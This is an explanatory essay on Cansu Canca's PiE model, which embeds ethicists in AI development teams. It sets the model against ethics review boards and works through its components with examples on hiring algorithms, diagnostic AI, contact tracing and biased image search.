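# Cansu Canca's Puzzle-solving in Ethics (PiE) Model for AI Development Teams

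## What the PiE Model is and why Canca proposed it

In the Puzzle-solving in Ethics (PiE) Model, ethicists join the engineers, designers and managers of an artificial intelligence (AI) project from its start and work out the ethical questions with them. The philosopher Cansu Canca and her organisation, AI Ethics Lab, propose it as an alternative to the ethics review board, a committee that examines a project from outside and then approves it, asks for changes or blocks it. The Lab became active in 2017, according to its own profile, and began to develop and use the model in 2018, according to its *The PiE Model*. Most descriptions of the model come from Canca or the Lab, which sells it to organisations as consulting, so they are good evidence of what the Lab sets out to do but much weaker evidence that the model works.

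Canca came to AI from health ethics. She has a doctorate in philosophy, specializing in applied ethics, and Northeastern University's biography credits her with more than a decade of work on population-level bioethics, including resource allocation and research on human subjects. In an interview for Northeastern Global News' *What do corporations need to ethically implement AI?* (2024), she said she made the move because AI systems were arriving in health care, where they made predictions and allocated resources. Those decisions are full of value judgments, and nobody really knew how the systems reached them. She looked for a group of philosophers working on this with industry and found none. She still runs the Lab and now also directs the Responsible AI Practice at Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI, which bases its own framework on PiE.

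### What makes an ethical question a puzzle

The Lab uses "ethical puzzle" to mean a situation in which the right decision would make people better off, but nobody knows in advance what that decision is. Canca's usual example is fairness. When a company shows her a model and asks whether it is fair, she can't answer until the company has settled what fairness means for this product. It could mean producing equal outcomes for different groups, or treating every individual in the same way. Philosophers have worked out several conflicting definitions.

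The word "puzzle" also makes the conversation less accusatory. In *The Ethical AI Puzzle with guest Cansu Canca*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast Building AI Boston, Canca recalled researchers who took her arrival as an insult and asked whether she thought they were irresponsible. She answers that it isn't personal, because the questions are hard for everyone.

The Lab prefers "puzzle" to "problem" because it wants to give opportunities as much weight as risks. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, *PiE Model*, Canca described the opportunities as cases where an AI system could resolve an existing ethical problem. On the podcast, she gave the example of a bank that wants software to find every applicant who qualifies for a loan. The bank's old records carry racial and gender bias, and they leave out people who never had access to a bank. A team that looks only for risks might be content if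 the software discriminates no more than the bank's staff did, without asking whether it could also reach the good customers the staff missed. Looking for opportunities matters because a board that reviews proposals for possible harm is unlikely to notice a benefit that no one proposed.

To solve puzzles, the Lab combines ethical reasoning with systems thinking and design thinking. Ethical reasoning draws on moral and political philosophy to make the values in a decision explicit and to test the arguments for each option. The Lab's page doesn't define the other two terms, but Canca's interviews suggest what they add, though she doesn't always use the terms themselves. Systems thinking looks at how parts affect one another. In Context's *Q&A*, she considered an organisation that links several language models, with one reading the email and another replying. She asked what gets lost between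 them and where a human still needs to step in. Design thinking turns the ethical conclusion into a feature of the product. She told Northeastern Global News that it isn't enough to make a value judgment: "you turn it into a design action".

### The bioethics principles

Canca made her case for the model in a March 2019 Forbes article, *A New Model For AI Ethics In R&D*. She starts from biomedical research, where ethics boards work from a short list of principles. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission wrote in the late 1970s to protect human research subjects, has three: respect for persons, beneficence (which here covers both avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp, who had worked on the report, and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which has four: respect for autonomy (a person's informed and voluntary decisions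 about her own life), beneficence, non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Beauchamp and Childress treat all four as *prima facie* principles, meaning each one binds unless a weightier one overrides it.

The Forbes article wrongly credits the four principles to the Belmont Report, though Canca (2020), in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, attributes them correctly. The error does not affect her argument. Her later work uses three core principles, with the avoidance of harm merged back into beneficence.

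### The argument against review boards

The Forbes article contrasts what Canca calls *ethics policing*, where outside boards review, approve or block projects, with *ethics integration*, where ethicists and the project team work through ethical questions together as they arise.

Canca argued that companies, universities and professional societies working on AI ethics were copying the policing model from medicine without asking how well it had worked there. They were drafting principles and setting up boards, much as medicine had done after its own scandals. Her main example was the AI4People initiative, which reduced 47 proposed principles to five. Four were the bioethics principles, and the fifth was explicability, roughly the demand that people be able to understand a system. Canca counts explicability as a means to the other four.

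Other sources support this description. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists review bodies that Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and Stanford set up between 2013 and 2020 as analogues of the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve nearly all US research on people. The Ada Lovelace Institute counts such committees among the primary ways research institutions deal with ethical risk. Canca's history is slightly oversimplified, though. She presents the boards as a reaction to the horrors of wartime research and what followed. Public demand for a full system did come after those crimes, but the Future of Privacy Forum (2019) traces the earliest formal committees to the US National Institutes of Health before the Second World War, where they reviewed high-risk studies in fields such as cancer.

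John Basl, a philosopher at Northeastern and a colleague of Canca's, thinks AI needs more of what bioethics has. In the Institute for Experiential AI's *Building an AI Ethics Ecosystem* (2025), he credits bioethics with tools for practitioners, governance that gives them a reason to use the tools, education, and research on new problems. Canca could accept most of that, since she takes her principles and theories from the same tradition, but she objects to ethics boards as an institution and to the way they use principles.

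Canca argues that a list of principles identifies what matters but doesn't settle conflicts, because nobody has ranked the principles. If asking for consent would delay a life-saving medical tool, autonomy is a reason to ask and beneficence is a reason not to, and a board with only the list has no basis for choosing between them.

Defenders of committees can answer much of this. Northeastern University's guide *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2021) advises committees to return to the values behind the principles and to build up precedents. Its example is informed consent in medicine, where conflicts between principles can be resolved without ranking them permanently. In an emergency, respect for a patient's life often justifies treatment without consent, but if the patient has left a valid directive refusing treatment, autonomy may take precedence.

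Canca's wording allows for this, since she aimed her criticism at boards that rely solely on principles. Her own remedy runs into the same difficulty. In 2020 she wrote that an ethics expert should apply ethical theories when core principles conflict, and she granted that even a full analysis may leave several permissible options, from which the organisation must choose. The lack of a ranking among principles is therefore a reason to include trained ethicists in the discussion, but not a reason to hold that discussion in a project team rather than a board.

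Canca's stronger criticisms are of the boards themselves. She wrote that they sit far from the researchers and act as all-powerful decision-makers, typically with no way to appeal their rulings. They look only for things to block, which implies that researchers can't be trusted.

The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) partly supports Canca's point about distance, warning that a committee might lack the expertise to review a particular case. The Northeastern guide recommends a committee of technical, legal and ethical experts, people who know the field of application, and a citizen, and would let the committee call in consultants. It also describes committees that review projects together with product teams during design, which comes close to what Canca wants. Committees don't have to block projects, either. Some only advise, and those with the power of approval can clear a project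 on conditions or ask to see it again after changes. *Governing AI-driven health research* similarly argues that IRBs face real challenges with AI and should be adapted to meet them. However, a second review by the same committee is not an appeal, so Canca's criticism about the lack of appeal still stands.

The criticism that ethics boards have too much power applies far more to IRBs than to company boards. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leadership. It also describes a board at Axon, which makes police equipment, that effectively ended in June 2022 after three years. The board's replacement gives feedback on a limited number of products. Neither company's board appears to have intimidated engineers, though two cases are too few to generalise from.

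### The power to stop a project

Canca concluded that ethicists should join project teams, as employees or consultants, and help solve ethical questions at every stage from research to product updates. Developers know the system and can spot problems early, and ethicists know how to analyse them. The obvious drawback is that this leaves no independent person who can say no to the team.

Committees that oversee research can prevent, monitor and halt studies. The Northeastern guide suggests protecting that power with a member from outside the organisation, rules against retaliation, and anonymity for individual votes. An ethicist on a project team has neither the power nor the protections by default. The company whose product she may have to oppose pays her, and her colleagues can overrule her. Canca herself told Context that most companies treat ethics almost as a branch of public relations,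 and that one can see this in when they hire and fire. *Human participants in AI research* calls independent review imperative for AI studies that involve people, and treats advice from peers as a useful supplement.

Canca has a good reply for ordinary cases. She wrote in Forbes that most ethical issues in AI are everyday problems that a team has to solve under time pressure while it builds the product. A board that meets occasionally can't make all those choices, and if the team makes them well, the board has less to object to. Fixing problems early also costs less.

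The reply doesn't cover projects that no one should build. For those, Canca relies on company policy, which is supposed to settle in advance questions such as whether the firm will work with the military or release research that others could use to do harm. Such a policy could include a right to halt projects, but neither the Forbes article nor the Lab's description of the model calls for one, so the objection still applies to PiE as the Lab presents it.

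This objection is much weaker against PiE combined with a board. The Northeastern guide lists ethics committees and ethicists on project teams among complementary measures, and in her article Canca asks for "more than merely" a board, which leaves room for one. Some of the independence can also come from where the ethicist works. A technology researcher, one of the experts in *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023), wanted ethicists to belong to a different institute from the developers but to contribute ideas during the work instead of judging it afterwards.

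Canca has since helped build something in between. In August 2022, Northeastern launched an advisory board of more than 40 experts with her as co-chair (Campus Technology, *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy*, 2022). A company brings a question, and a small group from the board works on it. "This is not a review board or a compliance board," she said (Northeastern Global News, *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future*). The Institute for Experiential AI (2025) still listed the board among its services three years later. The board gives a client outside judgment, which an ethicist on the payroll can't fully supply, but the client is free to ignore it.

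### From three components to four

The Forbes article divided the model into three components. The Lab now lists four, and three of them continue the old ones.

| 2019 | Today | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding ethics | Training | People who build, deploy or manage AI learn to notice ethical issues and act as "first responders" |
| Ethical analysis | Analysis | Ethicists and the team find the ethical puzzles in a product and look for solutions |
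| Company ethics policy | Strategy | The organisation sets procedures and a governance structure for hard questions that recur |
| No counterpart | Roadmap | The Lab assesses the organisation's needs and readiness and draws up a plan of action |

Only the Roadmap is new, presumably because a consultancy has to find out what a client already does before it can propose anything. The other changes are of scope. In 2019 Canca wrote about training mainly for developers, while the Lab now also trains the people who deploy and manage the technology. Strategy puts more weight than the old policy component did on who decides and by what process, and a rule about stopping projects would fit naturally there. The speakers' bureau PepTalk, describing one of her talks, says puzzle-solving runs "horizontally" through the innovation process and "vertically" through the organisation. Analysis mostly covers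 the horizontal part.

### Her case in 2025 and 2026

Canca's recommendation has barely changed since the Forbes article. In a March 2025 interview, summarised in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Navigating the Ethical Challenges for Responsible AI* (2025), she said ethics should shape a project from the beginning, including its scope and choice of data. The summary still contrasts an ethics board with "true collaboration" between ethicists and developers.

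In the 2019 article, Canca objected to boards that had too much power. On Building AI Boston in 2026, she complained instead that most companies still have a governance committee of about five people who meet every two months, plus a one-page policy that amounts to telling everyone to be good. These complaints are about different bodies, so they don't contradict each other, but they call for different remedies. Moving ethics into the team makes sense if a board has too much power, but a company could also fix a slow, weak committee by giving it more staff and authority, as defenders of committees have asked. Canca is not against governance as such. According to its abstract, her May 2026 keynote at the *AIxEd Leadership Summit* would offer concrete components for governance models at universities, which she thinks have been remarkably slow to act.

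In her 2019 article, Canca already wanted ethical analysis to continue through product updates. She now says more about this iteration. A team should make the best decision it can with the information it has, publish its approach, watch the results and correct itself.

The business case has grown most. In 2019 it was a passing remark that early fixes save resources. By 2026 Canca was arguing at length that ethical work usually produces better technology, because a biased loan system loses good customers and a facial recognition system that fails on women and people of color doesn't work. She said she has to oppose a business's interests in only a few cases. That may well be right, and saying so probably helps convince companies to bring in ethicists. But in those few cases the company has a financial reason to go ahead, and an ethicist without the power to stop the project can only try to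 persuade the company not to.

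## How a team analyses a product

The Analysis component of the PiE Model applies to a single product or project. AI Ethics Lab makes only one part of it compulsory, an evaluation with the Lab's rating tool, the Box. Clients can add joint puzzle-solving sessions with ethicists, sessions on how users will experience the product, mentoring, and help with handing the system over to the people who will run it. Taken together, Canca's 2020 article and the Lab's manuals give this order of work:

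1. The team lists the ethical concerns that the product raises.
2. It rates the product with the Box, principle by principle.
3. Where principles conflict, it decides whether they are core principles, which protect something valuable for its own sake, or instrumental principles, which are valuable because they serve a core one.
4. If the conflict is between instrumental principles, the team replaces one with another, or uses one to make up for a weakness in another.
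5. If core principles conflict, an ethicist joins and applies theories from moral and political philosophy.
6. If several options are still permissible after that, the organisation chooses among them by its own stated priorities.

### Core and instrumental principles

The procedure depends heavily on step 3. Canca takes her core principles from bioethics: autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, and justice. She treats transparency, privacy, consent and accountability as instrumental. For example, she argues that people value transparency because it lets them understand and audit systems that affect them, rather than for its own sake.

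Canca therefore considers instrumental principles interchangeable. She compares two products. One estimates risk for judges who set bail and parole. Explainability (being able to see how a system reaches its result) is crucial there, because judges and defendants need it to engage with the system and check that it is fair. The other product optimises energy use in cars. Drivers need to know what the software does and whether it is safe, and developers need to test it rigorously, but neither group has to follow its calculations. Canca would give up explainability if it made the car software less accurate or less safe, and she sees no ethical dilemma in doing so.

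The Lab also uses the distinction to find concerns that a company has missed. In *A Guide to the Dynamics of AI Principles*, Usta, Al-Qutub and colleagues (2020) analyse Google Duplex, which books appointments by phone in a natural-sounding voice. They sort Google's seven published principles under the three core ones, and only privacy ends up under autonomy. They then list what each principle means for Duplex, such as preventing scams (safety) and helping people with speech problems (social benefit). When they check whether this list protects all three core principles, they find that it doesn't, because it leaves out deceiving people about whether they are talking to a machine and the damage this could do to social trust.

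Usta and colleagues call Google's oversight completely avoidable, which is easier to say after a public outcry about the deception. The case shows that the method can organise a known problem, but not that it would have found this one. They also wrongly date Google's principles to March 2018, before Duplex. Google published them in June, a month after it announced the system.

The Lab applied the same sorting to the roughly 100 sets of AI principles that organisations had published by 2020. Canca reports that about 25–30% of the principles concerned autonomy, 32–34% harm and benefit, and 36–41% justice, with similar shares across industries and regions. She attributes justice's larger share to its breadth, since it covers equal treatment, equal opportunity and protection of the worst off.

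These percentages depend heavily on how the Lab sorts principles. The list in AI Ethics Lab's *Big picture testing* puts explicability under autonomy, harm, benefit and justice, and splits transparency among three of these according to its purpose. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, instead counted how many documents mention each principle. Transparency appeared in 73 of 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that shared a principle often interpreted it differently. The Lab's count is decent evidence that organisations care about all three kinds of value, but it doesn't show which value they would give up in a conflict. Canca thinks settling this is the main reason for a company to write its own principles.

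### Rating a hiring algorithm

The Box is a set of sliders, one for each instrumental principle, running from none through low and medium to high. A team can switch off a slider that doesn't apply. AI Ethics Lab's instructions are inconsistent about what the sliders measure. In the manual, *The Box* (2020), users rate how strongly each principle applies to the technology, while on the website they rate how well the technology adheres to it. A bail tool that nobody can explain would rate high for explainability on the first measure and low on the second. The manual's example only makes sense as a rating of adherence.

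In that example, a team is building software to shortlist job applicants for a large technology firm. Human resources (HR) staff will read only the CVs that score above a threshold. The team trains the model on the firm's past hiring decisions. It knows that men have always dominated the firm's leadership, so it hides each applicant's gender from the model.

| Core principle | Instrumental principles in the Box | Rating of the hiring algorithm |
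|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Human control, transparency, explainability, information, agency, consent, privacy | Low on transparency, explainability and human control, because neither applicants nor HR understand how the system works or where it fails |
| Avoiding harm and doing good | Accuracy, reliability, security, safety, well-being, impact, efficiency | Average on well-being and impact |
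| Justice | Distribution of burdens and benefits, equality, non-discrimination, protecting the vulnerable, accountability, contestability | Low, because the data are probably biased against women and applicants have no way to appeal |

According to the manual, masking gender is unlikely to be enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a firm that has tended to hire people with an unbroken employment record. If 60% of the men and 20% of the women have one, a model that selects on this feature will shortlist 300 men and 100 women, even with no data on gender. Women would make up half the applicants but only a quarter of the shortlist.

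The manual stops at the ratings. The remedies below are not the Lab's, but they follow its procedure.

The team could start by checking whether an unbroken record predicts good work. If it doesn't, the team should remove that feature, retrain the model and count the shortlist by gender again, because some other feature may have the same effect. The team needs to know the applicants' gender to do that count, so privacy conflicts with non-discrimination. Step 4 works well here, since both principles are instrumental and the team can compromise by keeping gender in a separate file, used only for testing, that neither the model nor the recruiters can access.

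Other measures substitute less well for explainability. If the team keeps a model that nobody can explain, HR could read a random sample of the rejected CVs, and applicants could have a right to appeal. Those measures would catch many of the errors that an explanation would reveal, but a rejected applicant still wouldn't learn why the model rejected her.

The case is harder if an unbroken record really does predict good work. To shortlist 200 men and 200 women, the firm would have to pass over 100 men with unbroken records in favour of 100 women without them. Some people would call that fair because the outcome is equal, and others would call it unfair because the standard isn't the same for everyone. Both views are about justice, so no two core principles conflict, and under the Lab's rule there is no real dilemma and no need for an ethicist. Yet Canca uses this same dispute over what fairness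 means as her standard example of an ethical puzzle. The procedure would be better if teams also called in an ethicist when two interpretations of the same core principle conflict.

### When core principles conflict

In Canca's example of a real dilemma, developers are building a tool to diagnose a dangerous and highly contagious disease. To make it accurate, they need large amounts of personal data that they can't completely anonymise, but asking for consent would delay the tool.

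She had already described how an ethics expert might reason about such a conflict. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, took the general case of diagnostic AI and privacy, and looked first for a technical way out. If developers can build the tool without violating anyone's privacy, nobody has to rank the two values. Only if that fails do ethical theories need to settle the trade-off, and she considered three kinds:

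- Utilitarians, who judge an action by its effects on overall well-being, would make the tool as effective as possible while keeping privacy violations to a minimum. They might still disagree about exactly where to draw the line.
- Kantians, who hold that people must be treated as ends and never merely as means, would ask what privacy requires when only sophisticated methods could trace the data back to a person, and whether there should be a strict rule against using such data.
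- Theorists of social justice would look at how the decision affects different parts of society. They might object, for instance, if poorer patients supplied most of the data and richer ones got most of the benefit.

These questions are more precise than "autonomy or beneficence?", and a team could investigate some of them. But the theories can disagree. A utilitarian may well go ahead where a Kantian refuses, and Canca gives no rule for choosing between them.

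A change of design could reduce the conflict. Canca doesn't propose specific changes for the diagnostic tool, but two are fairly obvious. Each hospital could train the model on its own records and share only the model updates, without the records leaving the hospital. That would reduce the privacy risk, though the patients still wouldn't have consented. Or developers could begin with the records of patients who have consented and add others as they agree, but the tool would be less accurate in the early months, when accuracy may matter most.

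Canca worked through a real conflict of this kind early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could record who had been near whom and warn people who had been exposed, but a badly designed app would also give governments a powerful surveillance tool. In *Why 'Mandatory Privacy-Preserving Digital Contact Tracing' is the Ethical Measure against COVID-19*, Canca (2020) again started with the design, proposing an app that stores encrypted data on the phone, records encounters anonymously over Bluetooth, and has open code that ethicists and rights advocates can audit. With those protections, she argued, the app would reveal less than an official who interviews patients about their contacts, and it would restrict people far less than a lockdown. Voluntary use would leave large gaps, since only about one in six people in Singapore had downloaded the country's app. She concluded that making the app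 mandatory was the only ethical option for governments.

Johns Hopkins University's *Digital Contact Tracing for Pandemic Response* (2020) came to the opposite conclusion, advising governments not to require such apps while their benefits and burdens were uncertain and calling for more real-world testing of the technology. Much of this disagreement is about facts. Canca's argument depends on the app working and its privacy protections holding, and in April 2020 nobody knew whether either was true on a national scale. In her conclusion, Canca also says little about consent, which the Box lists separately from privacy. A person forced to run an app has lost a choice even if the app reveals nothing about her. Canca's best answer is her comparison with mandatory testing and vaccination, which also override consent, but those measures had a much longer track record.

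### The Mapping and biased image search

Teams can also practise this kind of analysis in a workshop. AI Ethics Lab's *The Mapping* describes one that Canca developed with Laura Haaber Ihle. It is a game played on the floor, with versions lasting two hours, one day or three days. The players structure an ethical problem, test one another's ideas and work towards a solution that is ethically justifiable and technically feasible. The longer versions leave more time for the technical side. The Lab wants participants to reach a position through reasoning instead of intuition.

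In 2018, AI Ethics Lab ran the workshop in Boston in May, Istanbul in August and London in September. The problem each time was that image searches for words such as "professor" or "CEO" returned overwhelmingly white men. In one invitation, AI Ethics Lab welcomed people with no background in the subject and said that participants would also check whether their solution worked in other cases, such as the answers of voice assistants. The announcements don't include results, so they don't show whether participants found better solutions than they would have in an ordinary discussion.

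Canca later wrote up a related analysis in a short chapter that builds on the workshop, *Did You Find It on the Internet?*. Women held 42% of tenured and tenure-track posts at US universities, but for a long time only 10–15% of the images for "professor" showed women. When Canca checked Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in May 2021, the figure had risen to 20–22%. She considers what three common values would require:

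- Accuracy means matching the real proportion of women. That raises the question of whether to use the local or the global figure, and whether the results should also match the real distribution of race, age and class.
- Equality, if it means equal representation, requires as many women as men. If it covers every combination of identities, the results might stop being useful.
- Agency might mean putting the most-clicked images first, but Canca doesn't think a click expresses an informed choice. Users could choose their own settings, except that most people keep the default, and the company still has to decide what the default is.

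She concludes that such values help formulate the problem but can't solve it. She calls for ethical analyses to inform a public debate about the trade-offs, and doesn't recommend a ranking.

Canca could have taken the analysis a little further. Based on the US figures, 42 of every 100 images should show women if the goal is accuracy, and 50 if it is equality. The search engines showed about 20, so either goal would require a large increase, and a company could make most of the change before choosing between them. The right correction will vary by occupation. *An Image of Society* (2021) compared image searches for common occupations with the US workforce and found a smaller gap. For a field in which half the workers were women, about 42% of the images showed women.

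### Are privacy and transparency only means?

Andes, Lau and colleagues (2024) cite Canca's article in *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI* but divide the principles differently, counting explicability and accountability among six core principles. They do so mainly because they think separate principles are clearer and easier to apply. This practical reason doesn't show that explicability or accountability is valuable for its own sake, so it is a weak objection to Canca.

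A better objection draws on a view that *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019) attributes to the philosophers Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi, that transparency is what makes it possible to put AI ethics into practice at all. Transparency would then still be a means, but one that a team can't do without. Canca is too quick to treat instrumental principles as interchangeable. Some means have no substitute, as her own bail case shows. A defendant can't challenge a score that nobody can explain, however accurate it is.

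Privacy raises a different problem. Suppose someone secretly reads a woman's messages, never uses what he learns and is never found out. He has caused no obvious harm, but most people would say he has wronged her. Canca can reasonably reply that he disrespected her autonomy, because it was her decision what to share. But this makes privacy look like part of autonomy instead of a tool for protecting it, and a team can't trade away part of a core principle as easily as a tool. Canca seems to accept this in the diagnostic case, where she treats disregard for privacy as a violation of autonomy, not as a trade of one tool for another.

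The distinction is still useful because it stops teams from demanding explainability where it does no good. But a team should also ask what would take the place of each principle in this product, which can't be determined from the sliders. Munn (2023) worries more broadly that efforts to operationalise AI principles run into trouble when they translate contested social concepts into technical terms. The Lab partly guards against this by calling the Box only the start of an analysis.

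### How much freedom the company gets

In step 6, the organisation chooses between the permissible options according to its own priorities. Suppose the ethicist in the diagnostic case finds it permissible either to wait for consent or to go ahead with strict safeguards. A company that ranks minimising harm above autonomy will go ahead, which also gets its product to market sooner. The patients whose records it uses have no say in the choice. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, Saslow and Lorenz (2019) complained that proposals for ethical guidelines often come from technology companies while citizens and even governments are marginalised. They wanted the debate to move from ethical principles to human rights.

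Canca's procedure limits this freedom by letting the company choose only among options that a full analysis has found equally permissible. If the company has written down its priorities beforehand, it also can't easily invent them to suit the case. But these limits depend on the quality of the analysis, which the company pays for.

Canca's 2019 essay responds to the proposal to replace ethics with human rights. She agrees that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a good tool for spotting problems, but the rights in it conflict just as principles do. A Harvard report on AI and human rights found that diagnostic AI would help the right to life and hurt the right to privacy, but it did not resolve the conflict. National laws are more specific, but she points out that they differ from country to country and that some governments respect the Declaration in name only.

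This argument works against the Declaration as a bare list, but human rights law also includes court decisions. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* points out that judges have long interpreted fairness in concrete cases and AI ethicists have often ignored their work. Chatham House takes the middle position that ethics and human rights complement each other and neither can replace the other.

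Andes and colleagues would follow the philosopher W. D. Ross and ask which duty seems weightier in the particular case, rather than use company priorities. They judge that autonomy outweighs the benefit of street lamps that record faces and sound to help solve crimes. Their method responds to the details of a case better than a fixed ranking does, but it relies on intuition, and a company's intuitions may favour its own product too. They accept that some disagreements may never be resolved.

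*Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024), a later set of guidelines for police by INTERPOL and the UN crime research institute UNICRI, combines Canca's approach with legal limits. It is part of a toolkit that Northeastern Global News' *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically* describes as based largely on Canca's work. The guidelines keep the division into core and instrumental principles and let agencies substitute one instrumental principle for another, but they add lawfulness, including respect for human rights, as a core principle that underlies all the rest.

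One of its examples is software that searches confiscated devices for evidence of child sexual abuse. The agency has to identify whose privacy the software would invade, find a legal basis for doing so, and establish that the goal is legitimate. It then has to show that the invasion is necessary and proportionate, which includes checking for a less intrusive alternative. If the law provides no clear basis, the agency should not buy or use the software, however highly it ranks public safety. The 2020 version of the Box has no slider for lawfulness, but a commercial team could apply the same tests to the diagnostic tool before it considers its company's priorities.

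## How an organisation adopts the model, and where such efforts fail

A company that analyses its products one at a time will face many of the same ethical questions in the next product. AI Ethics Lab therefore uses the other three components of the PiE Model (Roadmap, Strategy and Training) to prepare the whole organisation.

### The Roadmap

AI Ethics Lab starts with three assessments. Each one determines how much the client needs of another component:

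- The Lab examines governance, procedures, workflow and existing guidelines to see what kind of Strategy the organisation needs.
- It goes through current and upcoming projects to see which of them need Analysis.
- It evaluates the culture and skills of the organisation to see what Training executives, developers and users need.

The Lab then draws up an action plan that sets priorities, and the client's leaders presumably decide how much of it to carry out.

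An obvious weakness is that the Lab judges how much a client needs the Lab's own services. A public standard would make that judgement easier to check. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, based on interviews and focus groups with over 90 specialists and practitioners, has 24 dimensions with five levels each, from "latent" to "leading". An organisation can download the workshop materials and rate itself. The Lab's description of the Roadmap has no comparable scale. However, a company has an incentive to rate itself generously, so an outside assessor still has some value.

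### Strategy and the use of precedents

Strategy deals with problems that are too broad, or come up too often, for each team to solve from scratch. The Lab sums it up as "Playbook, Process, People". It doesn't say which of its tasks belongs under which heading, but they sort fairly easily:

- The playbook sets out the organisation's main ethical risks, its values and priorities, the principles that follow from them, and example cases from its own field.
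- The process consists of procedures for applying the principles and for recording decisions, so that later teams can use them as precedents.
- The people are trained ethics staff, such as ethics officers and team leads, and an "ethics strategy board" that keeps the strategy responsive to the organisation's needs.

Precedents are probably the most useful item here. Suppose the team with the hiring algorithm decides to keep applicants' gender in a separate file, used only for testing, and writes down why. A year later, another team at the firm builds software to recommend promotions and faces the same conflict between privacy and non-discrimination. It can start from the earlier reasoning, but it has to check whether the cases differ. A promotion tool might cover only a few hundred employees, whom a colleague could recognise from the test file, so the old solution might need stricter access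 rules. A written record also makes it harder for a company to reason differently about a later product because it is more profitable.

A bad decision could become a habit. The Lab doesn't say who may overrule a precedent, though the strategy board would be a natural choice.

Canca's model includes a board that is responsible for strategy and doesn't review individual projects. In *A New Model For AI Ethics In R&D*, Canca has the organisation's ethics team set policy. The team should include ethicists and people from other departments, and its policies guide both the project teams and the leadership.

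### Training the first responders

The Lab trains developers, managers and "deployers", meaning people who use AI systems in their jobs. All of them learn the main ethical frameworks and the issues typical of their field. Canca thinks developers, her main "first responders", can learn ethical reasoning through tools they already know, such as logic. But she doesn't hold them fully responsible for ethics, because they aren't experts in it. She expects ethicists to share the work of finding problems and to do most of the work of solving them.

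A first responder therefore needs to know when to ask for help. AI Ethics Lab's *Leaders* lists this among the questions that training should answer, but gives no rule. The procedure for analysing products suggests one, which is to call an ethicist when core principles conflict.

Canca has pointed out a limit to training users. According to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Setting a Foundation for Responsible AI in Healthcare* (2024), she described a case at the insurer UnitedHealthcare in which staff had to choose between a physician's recommendation and an AI system's. She said the company penalised them if they didn't follow the AI. An ethics course wouldn't have helped those staff much, because they needed a different rule about penalties. Only management can change such a rule, which is a good reason to train executives too. Northeastern University's *Why it’s important for business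 executives to lead the way* quotes Canca as saying that responsible AI is "just not going to stick" unless leaders champion it.

### An AI health coach at three levels

In the 2019 article, Canca used the example of an AI health coach to show how the work is divided. The coach continuously collects a person's health data from wearables, social media and home assistants. It also asks about her preferences, weaknesses and goals, then advises her on living more healthily.

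| Level | What it covers for the health coach |
|---|---|
| Developers notice | Intimate data that insurers and employers would like to have; methods that could manipulate the user; training data that could cause more errors for some groups |
| Ethicists and developers settle together | How users give informed consent to sharing data and to being coached; how to balance individual preferences against public health; how to nudge people without violating their autonomy |
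| Company policy settles | Whether to sell the product to aggressive businesses or oppressive governments that could use the data against people |

Nudging is an example of how a question moves from the first level to the second. A developer might see in testing that users exercise more when the coach exaggerates their risk of a heart attack, and flag it. An ethicist could then point out that the warning works only because users don't know it is exaggerated, whereas a reminder at a time they chose would still work if they knew how it operated. The team might keep the reminder, drop the false warning and accept that people will exercise a little less.

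The third level is different because a project team can't answer for the whole company. Canca also notes that many ethical questions have more than one right answer, so a company needs a policy to keep its teams from contradicting one another.

The levels are less separate than they appear in the table. If the company sells the coach to employers, who offer it to their staff, a consent form designed for private customers may not be enough, because an employee might worry about how refusing would look. If the developers keep the data on the user's phone, it matters much less who buys the product. Canca discusses company policy last, but a company would do better to decide who may buy the coach before the team designs the consent form.

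### Northeastern's version

Northeastern's Responsible AI Practice offers nearly the same services as the Lab. The Institute for Experiential AI's *Ready to Deploy AI Responsibly?* lists a maturity assessment with an action plan (the Roadmap), governance made up of "People, Process, Playbook" (Strategy), analysis of products and projects, and training. The fifth service, advice, adds only the AI Ethics Advisory Board, because the Lab's Analysis already included one-to-one advice.

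The Lab promises to look for ethical opportunities as well as risks, while Northeastern describes product analysis in terms of impact, risk, compliance and damage to reputation. This slight change in emphasis may only reflect what large companies will buy.

The advisory board is for organisations that have no ethics team. Campus Technology reported that clients pay a fee for the experts' time, and that the chairs can decline a request if they see a conflict of interest or have ethical concerns. TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges* reported that the board had 44 members and would meet twice a year.

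TechTarget also compared the board to an institutional review board, which is misleading because the AI ethics board's advice isn't binding. "And then they're on their own," said Ricardo Baeza-Yates, the other co-chair. Canca's criticisms about power and appeals therefore don't apply to the board, but her criticism about distance does, because the board is even further from the engineers than a company's own board would be.

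Kashyap Kompella, an analyst, told TechTarget that such a board would be effective only if it could change how companies design and deploy products that breach responsible AI principles. The board may publish its recommendations if a technology is risky, which could make clients take its advice more seriously but could also put off the companies that most need it. Nigel Duffy, a former AI executive at the accounting firm EY, already expected some companies to keep such sensitive discussions in-house.

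### Evidence from workshops at Google

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of PiE, or a case study that names a client and reports what changed. AI Ethics Lab says in *Founder + Director* that Canca has advised Fortune 500 companies, but doesn't name them. The police toolkit that draws on her work is public, but it contains guidance and no test of whether PiE works. The best evidence on whether something like PiE could work comes from similar efforts.

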